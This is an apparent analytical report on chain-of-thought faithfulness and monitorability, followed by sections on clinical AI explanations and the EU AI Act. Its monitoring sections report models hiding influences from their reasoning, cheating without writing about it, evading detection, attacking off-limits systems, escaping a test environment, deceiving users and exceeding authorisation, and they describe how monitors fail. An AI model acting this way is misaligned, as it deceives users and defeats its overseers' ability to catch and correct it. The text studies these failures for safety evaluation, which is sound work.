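But a model's written reasoning need not include everything that affects its answer. The model produces each word through a large internal calculation, and something in the prompt can influence that calculation without being mentioned in the reasoning. On an easy question, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model would have given without it.

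### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers test for such omissions by planting an influence they know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows a design that researchers at Anthropic used in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question in the ordinary way.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, the hint may claim that a Stanford professor favours option C, or that C is in the answer key.
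3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. In the Anthropic experiment, according to Young, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

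Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that could be scored from the text changed 10,276 answers. The rates at which models acknowledged these hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that offered stolen answers, but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

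These rates depend heavily on how the responses are marked. Young marked the same responses with two automated methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Model | Rate with Sonnet as judge | Rate with phrase search and panel |
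|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

A release rule that required 90% would pass six of the 12 models with the phrase search and none with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The gap is widest for the professor hint, where the rates are 97.3% and 53.9%. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me check", produce an argument for C and never mention the professor again. The phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a stricter judge might not. Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so the experiment can't show which is more accurate.

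The wording of the hints also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the higher score partly to more explicit hints and partly to a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

A planted hint also tests only the influence that the researchers thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments is wrong, and something other than the argument may have produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were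 still not entirely faithful.

### Whether a monitor can use the text

A safety team may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. It may only need enough clues to notice that something is wrong. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or actions. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types:

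- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that the testers can check separately, such as whether a programming model cheated on its task.

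*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the main score, g-mean², as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a hint changed the model's answer in 100 responses, and another 100 had no hint. A monitor flags 80 of the hinted responses and 10 of the others. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flipped a coin would score about 0.25.

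A monitor that scores 0.72 can still raise many false alarms. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, 100,000 tasks contain 100 cases of misbehaviour. With the same error rates, the monitor catches 80 of them and also flags 9,990 innocent tasks, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. A monitor with the two error rates reversed would also score 0.72, but it would miss half as many cases and raise twice as many false alarms.

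Other papers use other formulas. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the geometric mean of the two rates for outcome-property tests, which would turn the same 0.72 into 0.85. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that adjusts for answers the model would have given without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 24 of 30 runs with the hint and 12 of 30 without it. The hint accounts for at least half of the 24. If the monitor attributes 9 of the 24 to the hint, the score is (9/24) ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. This formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get the maximum of 1, whereas g-mean² would give it 0.

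Chance can also distort the scores. Young compared one hinted response with one ordinary response, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testers sampled 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without. They used some of the responses to select questions where the intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would have favoured questions where chance exaggerated the effect.

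Some models misbehave too rarely for the outcome-property test to work. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) has no outcome-property result because the model never misbehaved on the one public data set. OpenAI likewise leaves out outcome-property results with fewer than three positive cases. A release gate would need a rule for such models. If missing evidence never counted as a pass, as in Zeloni and colleagues' gate, the gate could block a model because it rarely misbehaves.

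### Readable reasoning and good behaviour

A model can have some of faithfulness, monitorability and good behaviour without the others. A programming model that writes "I'll hard-code the expected output" and then does so is faithful and easy to monitor, but it is cheating. A model that completes an easy task properly without writing any reasoning behaves well, but a monitor has no reasoning to read. A model can also invent a reason for its answer while mentioning in passing the hint that influenced it, so a monitor may detect the hint's influence even though the explanation is unfaithful.

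Monitorability scores also depend on the monitor. In one of OpenAI's programming tests, GPT-5.6 Sol lost points because the monitor flagged honest solutions that looked suspicious, including some where the model had tried a shortcut and then removed it. A better monitor would have raised the score without any change to the model.

### GPT-6 Astra: less monitorable and released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI called the fall in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial.

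Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained on a few tests, including one with health questions that contained a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, while monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse.

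Astra may write less reasoning than Sol because it needs less. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on competition mathematics without letting them write any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. In tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded and was generally better at this than Sol.

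OpenAI released the model because other tests indicated that its behaviour had improved. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% of runs | 19% of runs |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits system during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work, without instructions on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
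| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The company described the main protection against harm as the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. It treated monitoring as an additional protection and extended it to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

The coding result depends partly on monitorability, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. A model that wrote less might have received fewer flags for the same conduct. This effect would have to be large to explain the whole difference. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to have behaved equally badly. OpenAI's production monitor also has access to the model's actions, so I would not dismiss the improvement on this ground alone.

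 The hacking exercise doesn't have this weakness, because testers could check directly whether the model had attacked the planted system.

The evidence from outside testers was more mixed. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for its testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

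On 9 September, OpenAI updated the card to caution that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the card doesn't quantify that limit.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved after alignment tests

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

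Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would carry on without permission.

OpenAI released one model despite its lower monitorability and held back the other because it behaved worse. This fits OpenAI's view that alignment is the main protection, but two decisions are little to generalise from. Neither news report gives the test scores or the level that GPT-6.1 Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether its monitorability affected the decision.

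OpenAI has since made the process more formal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Monitorability is therefore part of the evidence, but the company does not describe a minimum score.

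### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Training can damage monitorability if it rewards models for how their reasoning looks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader reads the chain of thought and deducts points when the model writes about cheating. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to cheat without writing about it, its reasoning looks better, but a monitor reading that reasoning no longer finds evidence of the cheating.

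OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders can still penalise cheating they find in the model's actions. The recommendation is an attempt to avoid Goodhart's law by using the chain of thought as a measure but never as a target.

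The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders saw chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer, from an outside safety organisation, mostly agreed with its analysis.

Following the rule may not be enough, either. Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra's reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had more control over what it wrote, and found that this control had increased along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

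Hiding the written reasoning from graders also doesn't stop a company from releasing whichever version of a model has the best monitorability score, like the lender choosing among 30 credit models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the decision to deploy.

### Monitorability as a condition of release

A good argument for making monitorability a release condition is that other safety evidence depends on it. When Astra attacked targets outside the hacking exercise, AISI could see from its reasoning that it had often considered the limits and gone ahead anyway. The actions alone could have looked like a misunderstanding. The reasoning also showed that Astra sometimes suspected it was in a simulation, and this suspicion makes its behavior in a real system harder to predict. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw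 only actions.

A common requirement could also stop companies from giving up readable reasoning one step at a time. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

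The first argument against relying on monitorability is that it can disappear quickly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. A safety argument that depends on readable reasoning may therefore fail for the next model, even if it was sound for the current one.

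A threshold would also be easy to meet in unhelpful ways. Since longer reasoning tends to score higher, a developer could test the model at a high reasoning setting and sell it at a low one. The release criterion would have to specify the monitor, the formula and the reasoning length, and require tests at the settings customers will use. Even then, a model that misbehaves could pass because its misconduct was easy to see in its reasoning.

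Developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning if they also monitor other evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that combines probes of the model's internal activity with reviews of its reasoning, tool use and full transcripts. OpenAI tested it on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test.

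In a pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Even readable reasoning goes unmonitored if the system fails to collect it.

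Monitorability seems more useful as a guide to how much other evidence to require than as a pass mark. If it falls, results that depend on reading the model's reasoning should count for less, and the developer should have to supply more evidence from the model's actions, its internal activity or outside tests. OpenAI's promise about a limit has roughly this form, but the company hasn't stated the limit, so outsiders can't hold it to one.

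An outside team is now examining part of the question. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

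## Clinical AI: whether explanations help people catch errors

An AI model's explanation protects a patient only if the doctor notices when it shows the model relying on something irrelevant, and then overrules the model. No explanation score measures whether doctors do this. A hospital doctor may have a few minutes to check a prediction and its explanation, while the independent assessors inside OpenAI have four months to look for problems.

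Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed real cases of acute respiratory failure. They read about each patient's symptoms and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

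The clinicians were right 73% of the time on two cases they assessed without AI. They then assessed six cases with a model's predictions. In three of these cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an explanation with each prediction and 231 saw only the predictions. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray the model used most.

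One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another favoured a diagnosis of heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports the results.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points |
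|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

Adding heatmaps to the biased models recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement was 2.3 points, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding, and that it was not statistically significant.

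The heatmaps highlighted bones and fat because the models were using them. The heatmaps could therefore have scored well for faithfulness, and a release gate based on that score could have passed models that made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The experiment doesn't prove that every kind of explanation would fail. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not what it inferred from them. A clinician who sees colour over a collarbone has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age, whereas the sentence "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would be much easier to reject. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

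### Newer studies and what they compare

Much of the research on explanations in medical imaging is weak. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias.

In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would have shown a six-point gain from "explainable AI", without showing that 5.2 points of it came from the prediction.

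Two more of the eight studies measured people's opinions. In one, 118 people who weren't medical experts preferred counterfactual images to explanations from LIME and LRP. Counterfactual images show how a scan would have to change to get a different diagnosis. In the other, 97 clinicians gave heatmaps high ratings for trust and clarity. High trust is useful only if the model deserves it, and ratings can't show whether it does.

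Explanations can help people accept good advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), members of the public interpreted radiology reports. In cases where people's first interpretation tended to be wrong and the AI was right, final answers were correct 88.9% of the time with an explanation and 76.4% without one.

That is a real benefit, but persuasive explanations are dangerous when the model is wrong. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn that an explanation may persuade people while providing little evidence that the prediction is reliable.

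A fairer test includes both correct and incorrect advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes one such study of clinicians, which found that explanations improved overall performance. The measure combined accepting correct recommendations with rejecting incorrect ones.

This is probably the most encouraging result for explanations in these reviews, but a measure that combines accepting correct advice with rejecting wrong advice can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, doctors accept 60 of the correct ones and reject 12 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 76 and reject 6. Their overall accuracy rises from 72% to 82%, but they catch half as many of the model's mistakes.

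The review doesn't give this breakdown for the clinician study, but it cites the study as one of three in which clinicians showed signs of over-reliance on AI or related biases. Anyone using such a study to support a release should ask for the two rates separately.

Wrong AI advice can strongly influence clinicians' judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had staged the suggestions and chosen the error rate, so the figures don't predict performance with a real product.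 They do suggest that an explanation has to counter the influence of a wrong suggestion as well as supply missing information.

Telling people how uncertain a model is may help, but it can also lead them into errors. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial from 2025, found that pharmacists could rely too much on an AI that gave only its verdict. When the AI also showed its uncertainty, they became more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions that it had advised them to accept.

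A simple warning takes less work to provide than an explanation. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of the others. These later reports are weaker evidence than catching the errors at the time, and the two groups' estimates of the error rate didn't differ significantly.

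### Whether scores predict human judgements

Experiments with clinicians are slow and expensive, so a developer might hope to use a computed score instead. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024). They showed 24 annotators explanations of how models had classified everyday images, such as animals, vehicles and monuments. Five annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions, giving 633,000 ratings across 20 explanation methods.

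In one question, annotators rated whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted label. The researchers calculated faithfulness with four baselines, and its correlation with these ratings ranged from −0.047 to 0.111. The highest correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ratings.

Stability did somewhat better: more stable explanations tended to get higher ratings, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.33. Heatmaps that concentrated on fewer pixels got slightly lower ratings on average, even for how easy they were to understand, although complexity scores are based on the assumption that shorter explanations are clearer.

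The annotators couldn't see what the models had computed, so they were judging plausibility, and these results don't show that the faithfulness scores are wrong. However, a developer can't use a high faithfulness score as evidence that people will find an explanation sensible.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained software to predict the ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the software scored 0.47 against the annotators' most common answer, while individual annotators scored 0.85. The annotators' score is inflated because each one's own vote helped decide the most common answer. When the researchers optimised heatmaps for the predicted rating alone, some began to highlight made-up regions and miss real ones, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

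The annotators were all young adults in India, and their views may not match those of doctors reading scans. The paper reports that each annotator rated 147 explanations, but the 24 annotators would have had to rate about 4,400 each to produce the reported total, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

A computed score can also control which predictions people see. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding a prediction and leaving the decision to a person when the score for its explanation is too low. The paper's software, REX, learns from human ratings, using the attribution itself and measures of its faithfulness and stability.

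The test with real people used a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal, partly because the researchers could recruit participants who knew the subject. The study collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. REX would rank an explanation that people had rated well above one they had rated badly 64% of the time. An adapted version of Kazmierczak and colleagues' predicted rating would do so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

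The model's confidence in its prediction was no use, at 46%, so a system that withholds only uncertain predictions would still show people many explanations they consider poor.

REX did better on two medical data sets, at 67% for breast-cancer surgery and 77% for sleep stages, but no doctor rated those explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues simulated expert ratings using clinical guidelines. They counted an explanation as good only if it was also faithful and stable, and REX received the faithfulness and stability measurements as inputs, so its inputs already contained part of the answer. With real ratings, about a third of the rankings were wrong, even after the researchers removed explanations on which people disagreed.

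Both papers measure whether people approve of explanations, not whether better-rated explanations help them catch wrong predictions, so a high rating can't replace an experiment like the one by Jabbour and colleagues.

### Two proposals for medical assurance

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanations to the safety documents that England's National Health Service already requires. The NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 call for a log of hazards and their controls, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that these standards suit software with fixed rules but don't specify what evidence to provide about an AI model's reasoning.

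The proposal has five checkpoints:

1. While identifying hazards, the team examines which features influence the model most overall and records any worrying ones in the hazard log.
2. During verification, it uses methods such as SHAP and LIME to check whether the model's reasoning in individual cases fits clinical expectations.
3. During clinical evaluation, it gathers evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations.
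4. Before release, it summarises the findings in the safety case.
5. After release, it watches for changes in the explanations that might call for retraining or review.

Clinical Safety Officers, who already oversee these documents, would use the explanations as evidence. None of the checkpoints sets a minimum score. Gigiu illustrates the proposed framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis and offers no evidence from hospital use.

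The safety officer would at least read the explanations, not just a score. But the third checkpoint needs a harder test, because clinicians could call the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment clear and usable and still fail to act on what they showed. Kazmierczak and colleagues' annotators rated explanations higher for being easy to understand (3.46 out of 5) than for matching their own reasoning (2.83).

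A hospital could instead plant faults and count how many its clinicians catch. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has a design others could copy. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to each feature and gave doctors the resulting explanations without telling them they were false. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a more realistic setting, in which doctors treated six simulated intensive-care patients and received safe or unsafe AI recommendations. The third checkpoint would measure error detection directly if it used designs like these.

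The other proposal, in *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), is a method for planning and documenting AI projects. It uses a template of "quality gates", which are structured records of the decisions made at each stage of development. Developers fill in the template, and the provider remains responsible for proving that the system meets the required quality. Elia and colleagues focus on medicine but expect the method to work in other fields.

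Their worked example is a score for how faithful and robust LIME and SHAP explanations are, which addresses the risk that they are unfaithful. This is a sensible use of an explanation score because the team uses it to control the risk it measures. The template is generic, so the pass mark would presumably have to be adapted to each project.

Elia and colleagues call finishing the template "an immense endeavor" and invite others to contribute. They demonstrate the template on a technical guideline, but this demonstration does not test whether the gates keep unsafe medical products out of hospitals.

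### A model that relies on the scanner

Suppose a hospital develops a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Staff take a portable scanner to patients who are too ill to move and send everyone else to a fixed one. The model calculates

*f* = 0.1 + 0.3*c* + 0.5*p*

where *c* is 1 if the lungs look cloudy and *p* is 1 if the image came from the portable scanner. It flags pneumonia when *f* is above 0.5. A patient with clear lungs on the portable scanner scores 0.6 and gets a flag. A patient with cloudy lungs on the fixed scanner scores 0.4 and doesn't. In effect, the model detects the scanner.

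The attribution for the first patient is 0.5 for the scanner and 0 for cloudy lungs. This matches what the model computes, so the faithfulness score is perfect and does not reveal the fault to a reviewer. The same was true of the lender that refused people by postcode.

Whether a clinician notices the fault depends partly on how the explanation presents it. An explanation that lists "portable scanner 0.5, cloudy lungs 0" would probably make a radiologist suspicious, but it could also seem reasonable, because patients on the portable scanner are sicker. If the model recognised the scanner from the image, the explanation might be a heatmap with some colour around the edges, which a busy clinician could easily ignore.

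Someone reviewing the whole model has a better chance, because the scanner would top the list of influential features across all patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which a closer look at a model that predicted deaths in intensive care showed that it relied heavily on features such as a priest's visit. Such features may predict death well in one hospital, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting patterns change.

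Testing the model on patients from other hospitals shows how much harm the fault could do. In the hypothetical results below, each hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia.

| Hospital | Use of the portable scanner | Pneumonia cases caught | Other patients correctly cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which developed the model | Mostly for the sickest | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 90% |
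| B | For half of all patients, regardless of illness | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 50% |
| C | Never | 0 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 80% |
| D | Same as A | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 90% |

At Hospital B, the model does no better than chance. At Hospital C, it misses every case of pneumonia but is still 80% accurate because most patients don't have the disease, so testers need to report missed cases separately. A test at Hospital D finds no fault. An external test can reveal a fault only if the other hospital differs in a relevant way, so testers should choose hospitals with different equipment and routines.

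*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes an argument that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to achieve many of the goals of explainability. The results at Hospitals B and C support that view, but they don't identify the cause, which could also be a difference in the patients or in how doctors record diagnoses. Engineers who know that the explanations are faithful can trust the attribution to the scanner and change the training data. They would then have to repeat the test at Hospital B, because deleting the scanner field might not be enough if a model that sees the image could still recognise the scanner.

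Under Gigiu's framework, the team should enter the model's reliance on the scanner in the hazard log at the first checkpoint, if they recognise it as a hazard. Under Elia and colleagues' template, the explanation score would pass, and the developers would need a separate gate for performance at other hospitals. In either case, only a test at a hospital like C would show that the model could miss all 200 patients with pneumonia.

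## The EU AI Act and attempts to score compliance with it

A pneumonia detector like that one would come under the European Union's medical-device law and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One group consists of products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval under laws listed in Annex I, and the safety components of such products. The other group performs tasks listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants.

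The lender's system that refuses people by postcode would fall under Annex III. The fraud detector that Pathak describes may not be high-risk, because the Annex III entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. TRACE still maps its checks to the Act.

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

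| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | Who must do it | Who receives or checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale, on its design, logic and performance | Provider | Authorities, and any outside assessor |
| 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, plus instructions that state the system's limits | Provider | Deployer |
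| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and override it | Provider | The deployer's staff, who do the overseeing |
| 43 | A conformity assessment before sale, and another after a substantial modification | Provider | The provider itself, or an outside assessor for some systems |
| 86 | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Deployer | The person affected |

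Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person. None of the five articles names SHAP or any other explanation method. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. The postcode lender would therefore assess its own credit model. National authorities can demand the documentation later, and bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain it through those authorities.

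### No number in the law

The Act sets no minimum explanation score. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy in the instructions, along with the metrics they used, but has no matching rule for the quality of explanations.

A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, could still set a minimum explanation score. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves. A minimum score in such a standard would work much like a release criterion for every firm that followed it.

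The harmonised standards are late, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, gives their delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes a way to automate compliance checks but still treats harmonised standards as something to adopt once they exist. It mentions a 2026 specification for continuous assessment from ETSI, a European standards body, which it notes is not a harmonised standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, prescribes processes but not technical measures. The three technical projects described below would have had good reason to use a harmonised standard with an explanation threshold if one existed, but none of them uses one.

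Under the Omnibus, Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, so the dates that Pathak and Paul and Nandy give are wrong or out of date.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 43 and 86 are not in those sections, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 probably has little effect yet, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt indefinitely. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

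### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

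An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to hand over.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The description must let the customer understand which personal data the company used and how, and challenge the decision. The court suggested that it could help to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

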